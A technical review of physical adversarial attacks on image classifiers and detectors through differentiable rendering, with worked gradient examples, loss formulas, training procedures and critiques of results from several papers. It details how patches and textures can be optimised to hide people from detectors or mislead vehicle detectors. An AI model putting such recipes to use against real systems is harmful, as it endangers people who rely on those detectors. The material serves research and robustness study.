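Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to pixel $i$. The computer gets these numbers by running backpropagation through the network, as in training, except that the network's weights stay frozen. The chain rule then gives the derivative for texel $k$:

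$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = \sum_i g_i \, M_{ik}, \qquad \text{or for all texels at once} \qquad \nabla_x L = M^\top g$$

The gradient for each texel is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels that show it, each weighted by how much the texel contributes to that pixel's colour.

A tiny example has three texels and two pixels:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.6 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad I = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.58 \end{pmatrix}$$

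The first pixel lies midway between texels 1 and 2. The second lies on the object's outline, where texel 2 covers 80% of the pixel and a grey background of brightness 0.5 covers the other 20%, which adds a constant 0.1 to the pixel's brightness. Texel 3 is on the far side of the object.

Suppose the network returns the pixel gradient $g = (-1, 2)$, so the loss would fall if the first pixel became brighter or the second darker. The texel gradient is

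$$M^\top g = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \times (-1) \\ 0.5 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ 1.1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To lower the loss, the optimiser moves the texels against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the texels become (0.25, 0.49, 0.5) and the pixels become (0.37, 0.492). The loss falls by about 0.1 × (0.5² + 1.1²) = 0.146. This is an estimate because the network is not linear, so the gradient changes during the step.

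The first pixel became darker, although its own gradient alone would have made it brighter. Texel 2 contributes to both pixels, and the second pixel had the stronger gradient. An attacker who edits pixels directly avoids this conflict because each pixel can be changed separately.

### Why one view is not enough

Texel 3 received a gradient of zero because no pixel showed it. If the attacker optimised the patch using only this view, texel 3 would keep its starting colour.

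Now add a second view, with the object turned so that texel 1 disappears and texel 3 comes into sight against a black background:

$$M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad g_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_2^\top g_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -0.5 \\ -1.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average of the two texel gradients is (−0.25, 0.3, −0.65). A step of 0.1 from the original colours gives (0.225, 0.57, 0.565), so all three texels now change. Darkening texel 2 lowers the loss in the first view but raises it in the second, so the two gradients for that texel partly cancel. The loss falls by about 0.046 in the first view and 0.070 in the second. The drop in the first view is less than a third of what it was when the optimiser used that view alone. Similar conflicts across thousands of texels and poses are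 one reason why a pattern for many views is harder to find than a pattern for one.

This averaging is called expectation over transformation, and it uses a new $M$ and $b$ for every pose. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views per step. Because new poses took a lot of computation, they reused up to 80% of the views from the previous step. In simulation, they allowed any rotation of the object, small shifts, a camera distance between 2.5 and 3.0 units, and plain backgrounds of random colour.

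Brightness changes fit the same model. If a lamp or a printer changes every pixel from $I$ to $\alpha I + \beta$, the new matrix is $\alpha M$ and the new constant is $\alpha b + \beta$. For objects they planned to print, Athalye and colleagues drew the overall brightness factor from between 0.5 and 2, and a separate factor for each colour channel from between 0.7 and 1.3.

The model is inexact when a pixel is too bright to display. Xiao and colleagues cap colours at 1, and a pixel above the cap has zero gradient because slightly darkening a texel wouldn't change it. Light that bounces between two parts of the patch also breaks the model, because it multiplies one texel's colour by another's. Cast shadows don't break the model, because they only make some entries of $M$ smaller.

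### The training loop

The complete search repeats five steps:

1. Draw random views, each with a pose, a light and a background. For attacks on person detectors, choose a body as well.
2. Put the current pattern on the chosen region, render the object and lay it over the background.
3. Run the network on each image and compute the loss.
4. Send the gradient back through the network to the pixels and through the renderer to the texels. Ignore texels outside the region.
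5. Average over the views, add the gradient of the smoothness penalty, take a step, and clip the colours to the valid range.

For a targeted attack on a classifier, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\log P(\hat{y} \mid I)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the target label. This is the log-probability from the flat-patch objective with its sign reversed, so the views that don't yet fool the classifier again have the most influence on each step.

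For an untargeted attack, the optimiser instead raises the cross-entropy of the correct label. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, combine both in one formula:

$$C = -\,\mathrm{CE}(f(I), L_d) + \mathrm{CE}(f(I), L_i)$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output, $L_d$ is the label whose confidence should decrease, and $L_i$ is the label whose confidence should increase. Without the second term, the attack is untargeted. Xiao and colleagues print their targeted cross-entropy loss without the minus sign, so an implementation that minimises it as printed would lower the target label's probability. This is probably a misprint, because their attack did reach its target labels.

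An attacker who wants to hide a person from a detector has to suppress every box around that person. Both studies of patches on bodies use the highest confidence of any such box as the loss:

$$L = \max_b \; \mathrm{Conf}(b)$$

The loss is the highest confidence among the boxes around a person. If three boxes have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, only the first contributes a gradient. Once its confidence drops below 0.7, the optimiser lowers the second instead. The attack succeeds when every box is below the detector's threshold, which Maesumi and colleagues set at 0.6. An average over the boxes would suit this goal less well, because it could fall while one box stayed above the threshold.

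Maesumi and colleagues paired each of 1,400 background photographs with five camera angles (−10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 degrees), giving 7,000 combinations. With such a narrow range of angles, a patch on the back of the body would have received no gradient. They also shifted the body by up to 50 pixels in each direction and varied brightness, contrast and noise. They trained for 100 epochs (complete passes through the training data) and divided the step size by ten every 10 epochs. After 30 epochs the step size was a thousandth of its starting value, so the pattern must have taken shape early.

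Wang and colleagues used 21 angles and trained for 20 epochs, rendering one body at a time in front of eight backgrounds. Both groups trained on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card made for video games, so this kind of attack does not need much computing power.

### Why shapes are harder to optimise than colours

When a texel changes slightly, the pixels that show it change slightly too. But when a vertex moves, a pixel can suddenly switch from showing one object to showing another. Suppose a triangle with a value of 0.8 is in front of a background with a value of 0.2, and its edge is 3 pixels to the left of a pixel's centre. As a vertex moves the edge right, the pixel stays at 0.2 until the edge reaches its centre, then jumps to 0.8. The derivative is zero before and after the jump, so the pixel gives the optimiser no gradient for moving the vertex, even if a larger movement would reduce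 the loss.

*GenDR* points out that conventional renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere, but their gradients may still be meaningless. It requires a differentiable renderer to be continuous everywhere as well, so that no pixel's value can change abruptly.

Kato and colleagues keep the jump in the image but replace it with a ramp when they compute the gradient. In the example, the value rises by 0.6 over 3 pixels, so the slope is 0.2 per pixel. If a brighter pixel would reduce the loss, the gradient moves the vertex to the right. If a darker pixel would reduce it, they set the gradient to zero, because moving a bright triangle over the pixel can't darken it. They also set the gradient to zero if another surface would hide the edge at that point. Because they use the ramp only in the backward pass, the images are identical to those of a standard renderer.

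Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, object that such a mismatch between the image and its gradient can make the optimisation behave unpredictably. They soften the image itself, so that every triangle contributes to every pixel. The degree to which triangle $j$ covers pixel $i$ is

$$D_j^i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left( \pm \frac{d^2(i,j)}{\sigma} \right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the pixel to the nearest edge of the triangle. The sign is plus inside the triangle and minus outside. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the coverage is 0.5 at the edge itself. With their default value of $\sigma = 0.0001$, a pixel at a distance of 0.01 has a coverage of 0.73 inside the triangle and 0.27 outside. At a distance of 0.03, these values are already 0.9999 and 0.0001.

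The final colour is a weighted average over all triangles and the background. Triangle $j$ has the weight

$$w_j^i = \frac{D_j^i \exp(z_j^i / \gamma)}{\sum_k D_k^i \exp(z_k^i / \gamma) + \exp(\epsilon / \gamma)}$$

where $z$ is larger for closer triangles and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that sets the weight of the background. The default for $\gamma$ is also 0.0001. If two triangles cover a pixel equally and their $z$ values differ by 0.0001, the closer one has about 2.7 times the weight of the other. If they differ by 0.001, it has about 22,000 times the weight. As $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ approach zero, the picture approaches that of an ordinary renderer.

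With soft rasterisation, gradients also reach hidden triangles and can move a triangle towards or away from the camera. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that neither Kato's renderer nor the older OpenDR can do this, because both draw the image with a standard renderer. But larger values of $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ make the image blurry and partly transparent, so an attacker would be optimising the patch on images that a camera would not produce.

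A patch whose shape stays fixed doesn't need blurred triangle edges. Maesumi and colleagues set the blur radius in PyTorch3D to zero, which makes the edges hard. Both papers on patches for bodies describe replacing the traditional renderer as the major challenge in making the attack differentiable. But Athalye and colleagues had already optimised colours alone with an ordinary renderer, so for that task a differentiable renderer mostly saves the attacker the work of building $M$.

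### Shape gradients through the surface normals

Liu, Tao and colleagues avoid the visibility problem by ignoring it. For a sufficiently small movement, they argue, the set of visible triangles stays the same, and what changes is how brightly each triangle is lit. Their gradient for the vertex positions $V$ therefore runs through the normals $N$:

$$V \leftarrow V - \eta \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial I} \frac{\partial I}{\partial N} \frac{\partial N}{\partial V}$$

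where $\eta$ is the step size. The last factor has a simple form. For one triangle with the unit normal $n$ and a corner $v$,

$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial v} = \frac{h \, n^\top}{\|h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the shortest vector from the corner to the opposite edge. The paper describes it as pointing the other way, which would reverse the sign.

The factor $n^\top$ keeps only movement along the normal, because sliding a corner within the triangle's plane doesn't tilt the triangle. If a corner is 10 mm from the opposite edge, lifting it by 1 mm tilts the normal by about 0.1 radians, or just under 6 degrees. The same lift tilts the normal of a triangle half as tall by about twice as much, so small triangles can change the shading a lot with very little movement. Liu, Tao and colleagues refine their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices before the attack, though they say they do this to allow more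 freedom of movement.

This gradient accounts only for changes in shading, so the optimiser can't use it to widen an outline or to move one part in front of another. Liu, Tao and colleagues list the missing visibility derivatives as future work. They also assume matte surfaces, distant light and one colour per triangle.

They compare their renderer with OpenDR, which computes derivatives by automatic differentiation and ran out of memory above 3,500 variables. Their renderer handled more than 100,000, and a typical attack took fewer than 10 steps and a few seconds. They rate Kato's renderer as fast but less accurate, because it approximates both the image and the derivatives. As in *Soft Rasterizer*, the people making the comparison had an interest in promoting their own renderer, and neither group measured how well colour patches fool a network.

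Xiao and colleagues, who used Kato's renderer for their own attack on shapes, also object that when researchers attack a classifier through a custom renderer, it is hard to tell whether the classifier fails because of the altered object or because of the renderer's unusual images.

### Testing the result in a better renderer

Xiao and colleagues took altered meshes that fooled a classifier in Kato's renderer and re-rendered them with the same camera and lights in Mitsuba, a slower photorealistic renderer that they treated as non-differentiable. The targeted attack had succeeded almost every time in Kato's renderer. In Mitsuba, DenseNet and Inception-v3 mislabelled about 60% of the meshes but rarely gave the intended label, so much of the effect depended on the simpler renderer. The attack changed the meshes' shape, which works through fine differences in shading, so success might drop less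 for a colourful patch.

They also tried to prepare for a scene whose camera and lights were unknown. They first estimated the camera by matching the object's outline, then fitted five lamps and an ambient light to the picture, and finally optimised the shape under small random changes to these estimates. When the result was rendered in Mitsuba, the classifier labelled an airliner as a hammerhead shark, the target class. They report only this example and no success rate. The harder gradients are useful here because matching an outline requires derivatives with respect to the camera.

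Drawing the final object in a better renderer reveals the problem, but to fix it the attacker has to use that renderer during the search, and many simulators don't provide derivatives. Hull and colleagues note that differentiable renderers often lack simulation features, so researchers turn to tools such as Unreal Engine, a game engine, and CARLA, a driving simulator built on it, for varied scenes, lighting and simulated driving.

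Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every adjustable colour value in the patch in one backward pass. The attacker could instead change one value at a time and render again to see whether the loss falls, but the largest cloak patch has 14,073 adjustable values, so a single step would take 14,073 extra renderings per view.

### A real image with a substitute gradient

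Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, take the image from the real system and the gradient from a simple substitute. This technique is known as a straight-through estimator. Let $c(x)$ be the image from the simulator and $r(x)$ the image from a simple differentiable renderer. The network receives

$$r(x) + \mathrm{sg}\big[\, c(x) - r(x) \,\big]$$

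where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", passes on the value in its brackets but counts as a constant in the backward half. If the simulator gives a pixel the value 0.35 and the simple renderer gives it 0.50, the sum is 0.50 + (0.35 − 0.50) = 0.35. The network therefore evaluates the simulator's image, while the derivative comes entirely from the simple renderer.

They first tested the idea on printed photographs, without a substitute renderer. In the backward pass, they treated each pixel of the photo as equal to the corresponding pixel of the file. They printed six ImageNet pictures on an office laser printer, photographed them with a phone, and fed the cropped photos to the classifier ResNet-50. They were trying to make it give any wrong label. For each step of the attack, they made and photographed a new printout, 113 in total.

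ResNet-50 labelled five of the six unaltered printouts correctly. Xu and colleagues then allowed each colour value to change by at most 4/255, which is hard to see. After a 12-step attack on the digital files alone, ResNet-50 still labelled three of the printouts correctly, and after the attack with the printer in the loop, it labelled none correctly. With a limit of 2/255, it labelled three correctly after the digital attack and two after the attack with the printer in the loop. Six pictures are a very small sample, and the changes covered the whole picture instead of a patch.

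The second test used flat rectangular screens in 20 street scenes in CARLA and a version of the Faster R-CNN detector that recognises vehicles and pedestrians. The simple renderer was a perspective transformation, which fits a rectangle into the right place in the image but ignores the surroundings. The aim was to lower the detector's average precision, which falls when the detector misses objects or draws false boxes.

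| Pattern on the screen | Largest change per colour value | Simulator in the loop | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary artwork | none | – | 43.3% |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | yes | 33.2% |
| Adversarial | 4/255 | yes | 17.1% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | yes | 4.2% |
| Adversarial | no limit | no | 38.7% |
| Adversarial | no limit | yes | 0.0% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because they differ only in whether the search used CARLA's images. Without them, even an unlimited pattern did less damage than a barely visible one that the search had tested in the simulator at every step. The detector still found some objects when it scored zero, but Xu and colleagues explain that confident false boxes drowned out the correct ones. False boxes on the background rose from 15 to 157, and missed objects rose from 306 to 476.

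They argue that the substitute always gets the sign of the gradient right, since a brighter pixel in the file also comes out brighter in the photo. Their attacks on printouts use only the sign. The argument is convincing when each pixel of the file corresponds to one pixel of the photo, and they acknowledge that misaligned pictures break this assumption. On a 3D surface, the sign can be wrong even with perfect alignment. In the three-texel example, the gradient of texel 2 was 0.5 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.1. If the substitute renderer wrongly placed the second pixel in deep shade and used a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the gradient would be −0.1, and the optimiser would brighten a texel that it should darken.

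When the object is curved, the substitute renderer should therefore reproduce the lighting at least roughly. Xu and colleagues suggest PyTorch3D as the substitute for 3D meshes, but leave this and averaging over random views to future work.

### Learned renderers

The attacker can instead train a neural network to imitate the simulator or the camera, using many pairs of inputs and resulting images. Because neural networks are differentiable, the attacker can then take gradients through it. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier network that imitates a printer and camera together. RAUCA, an attack on vehicle detectors included in the survey by Hull and colleagues, uses a network to extract environmental conditions from the scene and accounts for them when optimising the texture.

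Liu, Tao and colleagues criticise this approach because the learned renderer is biased towards the style of its training images and gives inaccurate derivatives where it has learned imperfectly. They also report that an earlier attack through a learned renderer took 12 minutes on average to find an adversarial example. Errors in a learned renderer can also do more harm than errors in a straight-through substitute, because if the learned renderer supplies the image as well, the optimiser may find colours that fool the network only in the imitated images, and nothing in the loop would reveal this. With the straight-through method, a bad gradient can waste steps, but the loss always comes from the real simulator.

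## Do patterns optimised on 3D models fool image classifiers?

Patterns optimised through a renderer fool image classifiers, at least when the attacker has the classifier's weights and can recolour the whole object. In one test with 200 such textures, each with a wrong label chosen at random as its target, the classifier gave the target label in 83% of simulated views. Attacks that change an object's shape or the light on it also work, but often fail from viewpoints outside the training set. The evidence on patches that cover only part of an object is mostly indirect.

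Hull and colleagues survey 24 attack papers. The goal is misclassification in 18 of them, detection errors in 17 and lower network confidence in 10. One paper covers attacks on motion estimates and another covers attacks on depth estimates. Many papers have several goals, so the categories overlap. The 18 is only a rough count of the work on misclassification, because the survey's 24 papers include general works, such as the review by Wiyatno and colleagues, and leave out the study with the 200 textures.

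### Textures that cover the whole object

Athalye and colleagues made the 200 textures to attack Inception-v3. They took ten 3D models of objects with ImageNet labels: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. For each model, they chose 20 target labels at random and optimised a separate whole-surface texture for each label. They then rendered every textured object in 100 new random poses.

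| Texture | Correct label | Target label | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 0.01% | 31.2% |
| Adversarial | 1.1% | 83.4% | 15.5% |

Without any attack, Inception-v3 gave a wrong label in 31% of the poses, so an untargeted success rate would partly measure errors caused by unusual angles. It almost never gave the target label without an attack, so the textures account for practically all of the 83.4% targeted success rate.

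Unusual angles alone can cause many errors. According to Hull and colleagues, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) found that Inception-v3 misclassifies 97% of the pose space of objects that it recognises in their usual pose. Athalye and colleagues kept the object near the centre of the picture and at an almost constant distance, which probably explains their much lower error rate of 31%.

The textures also had to stay close to the originals, so EOT includes a penalty on visible differences. Athalye and colleagues measured these differences in LAB, a colour space where equal distances between colours look about equally different to people, which isn't true of red, green and blue values. The penalty compares rendered images rather than textures, so recolouring the turtle's belly doesn't increase the penalty for a view from above. Some of the resulting changes were invisible and others were easy to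 notice.

For each object and label, they tried four values of the penalty's weight $\lambda$ and report keeping the smallest one that still produced the target label in over 90% of 100 test poses. They probably mean the largest, because a smaller $\lambda$ permits stronger colour changes and makes the attack easier. The average success rate was 83.4%, so some textures evidently missed the 90% mark at every setting. Success rates varied between textures with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points and a long tail of low values.

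They had two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, 3D-printed in colour. The randomly chosen target classes were "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball, and for these two objects they also added camera noise during the optimisation. They photographed each print 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Printed object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
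|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 labelled ordinary prints of the same two objects correctly every time. Any of ImageNet's five turtle labels was accepted as correct, so confusing one turtle species with another did not count in the attack's favour. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". Two objects with one target each are too few to tell whether the attack worked less well on the baseball because of its shape, its target label or the print.

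The 3D textures needed changes about 100 times as large as those in the group's test on flat photographs, measured by average colour difference per pixel, and the success rate was still lower (83.4% compared with 96.4%). Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of transformations, which included any rotation of the 3D objects.

The geometry suggests two further reasons. Part of the pattern on a solid object is always hidden, whereas nearly all of a flat photograph is visible in every view. The object also fills only part of the frame, and the attacker can't recolour the background.

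### From one view to many

The task is far easier if the camera doesn't move. Xiao and colleagues used single-coloured 3D models of seven kinds of object: aeroplanes, bicycles, boats, bottles, chairs, dining tables and sofas. For each kind, they fixed 72 combinations of camera and light in which the classifier recognised the object. They tried to make the classifier label each picture as each of the other six classes, which makes about 3,000 targeted attacks per network and type of change.

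One set of attacks changed only the colours of the triangles across the whole surface, and another changed only the shape. DenseNet and Inception-v3 gave the target label in at least 99.8% of cases on average, and in at least 98.6% when the target was the hardest one for that class. The average colour change was only about 0.01, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw an altered object for two seconds chose its true class over the target class in 99% of 3,820 answers.

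Each altered object had to work in only one image, with a camera and lights that the attacker knew exactly. Xiao and colleagues then optimised shapes for several horizontal camera angles at once and tested them at 20 new angles in the same range. The table shows the share of new views in which the classifier assigned the target label.

| Training views | Range of 15° | Range of 35° | Range of 60° |
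|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

A wider range lowers the success rate, but much of the difference comes from how densely the training views cover the range. The average gap between views, calculated as the range divided by the number of views, is 1 degree in the best case (79% success) and 12 degrees in the worst (28%). Ten views across 15 degrees and 15 views across 35 degrees both leave gaps of about 2 degrees, and their success rates are almost equal, at 73% and 74%. The altered shapes therefore seem to work mainly close to the angles used in training.

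Liu, Tao and colleagues found an even steeper drop when they attacked ResNet-101. For a given object, they sampled 500 random views that the network classified correctly, optimised the shape on a few of them and tested it on the rest. A shape optimised on one view fooled the network in 0.6% of the unseen views, and one optimised on five views fooled it in 3.6%. Xiao and colleagues reached 67% with five views, and the range of views may explain most of the difference. Their views lay within 15 degrees of each other, while the 500 random views presumably came from all around the object.

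In a single view, the same method can be very effective. ResNet-101 labelled a turtle "assault rifle" with 87% confidence and a banana "slug" with 91% after small changes to their shapes. Liu, Tao and colleagues also altered a model of a jaguar so that the network labelled it as a cat from one side and as a dog from the other. These are selected examples, but the jaguar shows that an attacker can optimise different sides of one object for different labels.

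Changes to the light carried over to new views much better. Liu, Tao and colleagues described the light from all directions with 147 numbers, 49 for each colour channel, and left the object unchanged. Light optimised on one view fooled the network in 29.4% of unseen views, and light optimised on five views fooled it in 64.2%. Lighting probably carries over better because it recolours every side of the object at once, while a dent matters only in views that show its shading. They also tried a model of daylight with just three numbers, for cloudiness and the position of the sun, and still found lighting that fooled the network, but with more difficulty.

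The lighting result is weak evidence about patches, because someone with a printed patch can't control the sun. The shape result is also a poor guide, because dents change an image only through faint shading. Neither group tested how well textures optimised on a few views work from many. The evidence on that comes from the 200 textures, which worked under arbitrary rotation. The search that produced them kept drawing new random poses, so it left no fixed gaps between its training views.

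### When the changes need a physical meaning

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, compared several kinds of change on the same pictures. They used a neural network to render objects from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models. They then attacked two classifiers, AlexNet (an early network with eight layers) and ResNet-34, which they had trained to distinguish 55 categories. They selected 233 images that both classifiers labelled correctly and tried to produce any wrong label while keeping the change to each pixel small.

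| What the attack changed | AlexNet fooled | ResNet-34 fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Changing the normals works almost as well as changing the pixels because it gives the attacker nearly the same freedom. The attack stores a surface direction for every pixel and can tilt each one separately to make that pixel lighter or darker. Xiao and colleagues object that the resulting normals may not correspond to any plausible shape. Lighting and material have far fewer independent parts. The material is a single description of how the entire object reflects light, so one adjustment changes many pixels together and the attacker can't correct them individually.

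Zeng and colleagues then limited themselves to changes that someone could make to a real object. They used Blender, which produced more realistic images but no derivatives, and changed only 14 numbers: five for the lighting and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. To estimate the gradient, they moved a number slightly up and slightly down and rendered the scene both times. They tested 102 images and allowed 500 steps against AlexNet and 200 against ResNet-34.

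The attack fooled AlexNet on only 14 of the 102 images and ResNet-34 on only 6. The weak optimiser can't fully explain the low success rate, because the same procedure with the same number of steps fooled AlexNet on 99 images and ResNet-34 on all 102 when it could change individual pixels. The paper acknowledges that a stronger optimiser might find more physical examples. The physical changes also interacted in ways that are hard to predict. In one picture, rotating the object had little effect by itself, but adding the rotation to a colour change lowered the network's performance by a further 26%.

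They also ran the test in reverse. Starting from images whose pixel changes had fooled the classifier, they searched for normals, lighting and material that would reproduce those images. With AlexNet as the target, the reproduced images kept the wrong label in only 8 cases, and AlexNet classified most of the others correctly.

These results don't rule out effective realistic attacks, because a texture is realistic and still gives the attacker a lot of local control. The 14 numbers in Blender included a single colour for the object, with no way to paint a pattern on it. The experiment shows how little an attacker can do by moving or tinting an object, but it didn't test printed patterns.

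### How close the evidence comes to a bounded patch

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind the adversarial logo, came somewhat closer to an ordinary sticker in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*. They painted a "seed patch", such as a picture of a smiling face, on a 3D model of a car. The optimiser then altered the car's texture. To keep the result looking like decoration, they added a penalty for changing the outlines in the seed picture. The seed patch is only a starting picture. The objective as printed has no mask that freezes the colours outside a chosen region, and the paper describes the result as camouflage.

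Their loss doesn't use the classifier's final label directly. They compute a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to the score for the correct label, and then try to break up and weaken the hot regions:

$$L_d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{G_k}{N - N_k}$$

The map has $N$ pixels and $K$ separate hot regions. Region $k$ has $N_k$ pixels and a total heat of $G_k$. Suppose a map of 100 pixels has one hot region of 40 pixels with a total heat of 30. The loss is 30/(100 − 40) = 0.5. If the attack shrinks the region to 20 pixels with a total heat of 8, the loss falls to 8/(100 − 20) = 0.1. The hope is that different networks rely on similar regions, so that a texture made with one network will also fool others.

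Wang, Liu and colleagues optimised the texture with ResNet-50 and tested it on four other classifiers, so this is a black-box result. They placed the car at 155 points in the driving simulator CARLA and tested on 3,000 images. The table shows the share of images that each network labelled correctly. The middle column comes from a run without the attack loss, which left the seed picture almost unchanged.

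| Classifier | Unaltered car | Seed picture only | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 74.4% | 59.9% | 39.9% |
| VGG-19 | 40.6% | 50.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.5% | 47.9% | 32.5% |
| DenseNet | 71.9% | 75.1% | 55.4% |

The paper highlights a drop of 41 percentage points for ResNet-152, but 26 of those points come from the ordinary seed picture. For VGG-19 and DenseNet, the seed picture raised accuracy. Compared with the seed picture alone, the optimised pattern lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 points on all four networks. This effect is much smaller than the 41-point drop and far from the near-certain success of the white-box attacks on single views. Wang, Liu and colleagues also ran their own version of the attack by Xiao and colleagues, which came within three points of their result on every network.

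For a physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on an office laser printer, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone. Accuracy fell from 58% to 32% for Inception-v3, from 40% to 28% for VGG-19, from 42% to 30% for ResNet-152 and from 47% to 34% for DenseNet. The networks often failed on the unaltered toy, and the researchers did not test a toy car with only the seed picture, so it is unknown how much of the drop the optimised pattern caused.

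None of the groups in these five studies restricted the pattern to a small region of a mesh and measured how often a classifier gave a wrong label. The 3D-printed face patch from 2023 is bounded, but it attacks face recognition rather than a general image classifier. The 3D attacks found so far from 2025 and 2026 target detectors or robot-control networks. The case for bounded 3D patches against classifiers therefore rests on two separate findings, that a flat patch can determine the label of a whole image and that a texture covering a solid object can keep its effect while the object turns.

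Combining these results does not give a success rate for a bounded patch, because a patch covers less area than a full texture and can turn out of sight. However, the 200 textures had to resemble the original objects, while a patch can use any colours. The smaller area might therefore lower the success rate less than its size suggests, at least while the patch faces the camera.

### One label or many boxes

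A classifier can give a wrong answer even if it still registers the true object. It computes a score $z_i$ for every label and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives "banana" a score of 10, "toaster" a score of 4, and all other labels negligible scores. The probability of "banana" is then 99.8%. If a patch raises the "toaster" score to 13 and leaves the "banana" score at 10, the probability of "toaster" becomes 95%. The patch doesn't have to hide the banana because it only needs to be more salient, which is how Brown and colleagues explain their toaster sticker.

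A detector might give the same patch its own box and still detect the banana. To hide the banana, an attacker has to suppress every box that would detect it. Xiao and colleagues attacked the detector YOLOv3, which divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes for every cell. A 13 × 13 grid with three boxes per cell already gives 507 boxes. As in the attacks on person detectors, their loss is the highest confidence of any such box.

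Altering one object could also hide another from a detector. In an indoor scene, changing the shape or the colours of a 3D rabbit on a desk stopped YOLOv3 from detecting the table. In an outdoor photograph, adding an altered object made the detector miss a dog or a bicycle. The paper presents these as individual cases and gives no success rate.

Wang, Liu and colleagues made one version of the car camouflage against classifiers, which lowered accuracy by 26 points on average, and another against detectors, which lowered a measure of detection precision by 20 points. The difference fits the view that detectors are harder to fool, but the comparison is rough because the measures differ and the detector test has no control with just the seed picture.

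Salience explains less about whole-surface textures, because they replace all of the object's own colours. A bounded patch leaves most of a car visible, so it has to outweigh the remaining evidence for "car". Plain backgrounds also make the attack easier. The 200 textured objects appeared in front of a single colour, so the picture contained nothing else for the classifier to label.

### Results from an older generation of networks

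All the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks published between 2012 and 2016, from AlexNet to DenseNet. The results show that patterns optimised with gradients passed through a renderer can fool a classifier, but the success rates may be quite different for current networks.

In 2025, Hull and colleagues still listed three newer architectures, EfficientNet, ViT and DeiT, as targets for future work. EfficientNet is a convolutional network, while ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and relate every tile to all the others. The survey mentions one test on a transformer, in which Dong and colleagues (2022) searched for camera angles that make a classifier fail. ViT-B/16 was more robust to these angles than ResNet-50. That attack changes only the viewpoint, not the object's colours, so it can't show whether a transformer would also be robust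 to an optimised texture.

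## Is a patch trained on a 3D model stronger than a flat one?

A patch trained on a 3D model is probably stronger than a flat one on curved or bending surfaces, but the evidence is weaker than the papers on 3D patches suggest. In the most direct comparison, a 3D patch easily beat a flat one on rendered people, under conditions that favoured the 3D patch. In a fairer test on T-shirts, accounting for how cloth bends raised the success rate by 20 to 27 percentage points, but the method didn't use a 3D model. All of these experiments tested attacks on detectors, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

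### How a curved patch changes as it turns

Seen from far away at 50 degrees off-axis, a flat patch has 0.64 times its frontal width, because the cosine of 50 degrees is 0.64. Every part of the pattern narrows by the same factor. Now suppose that the patch wraps around a cylinder of radius $R$ and reaches 40 degrees to either side of the front. If the camera moves $\theta$ degrees to one side, a thin vertical strip at position $\varphi$ appears at $\cos(\varphi - \theta)$ times its true width. Adding up all the strips gives the total width:

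$$W(\theta) = R \int_{-40^\circ}^{40^\circ} \cos(\varphi - \theta)\, d\varphi = 2R \sin 40^\circ \cos\theta$$

The total width shrinks with the cosine of $\theta$, as it does for the flat patch, until the far edge starts to disappear at 50 degrees. The widths of the individual strips change differently. The table gives total widths relative to the front view and edge widths relative to a strip's true width on the surface.

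| Viewing angle | Total width, flat | Total width, curved | Near edge, curved | Far edge, curved | Share of arc out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0% |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0% |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 70° | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.87 | – | 25% |

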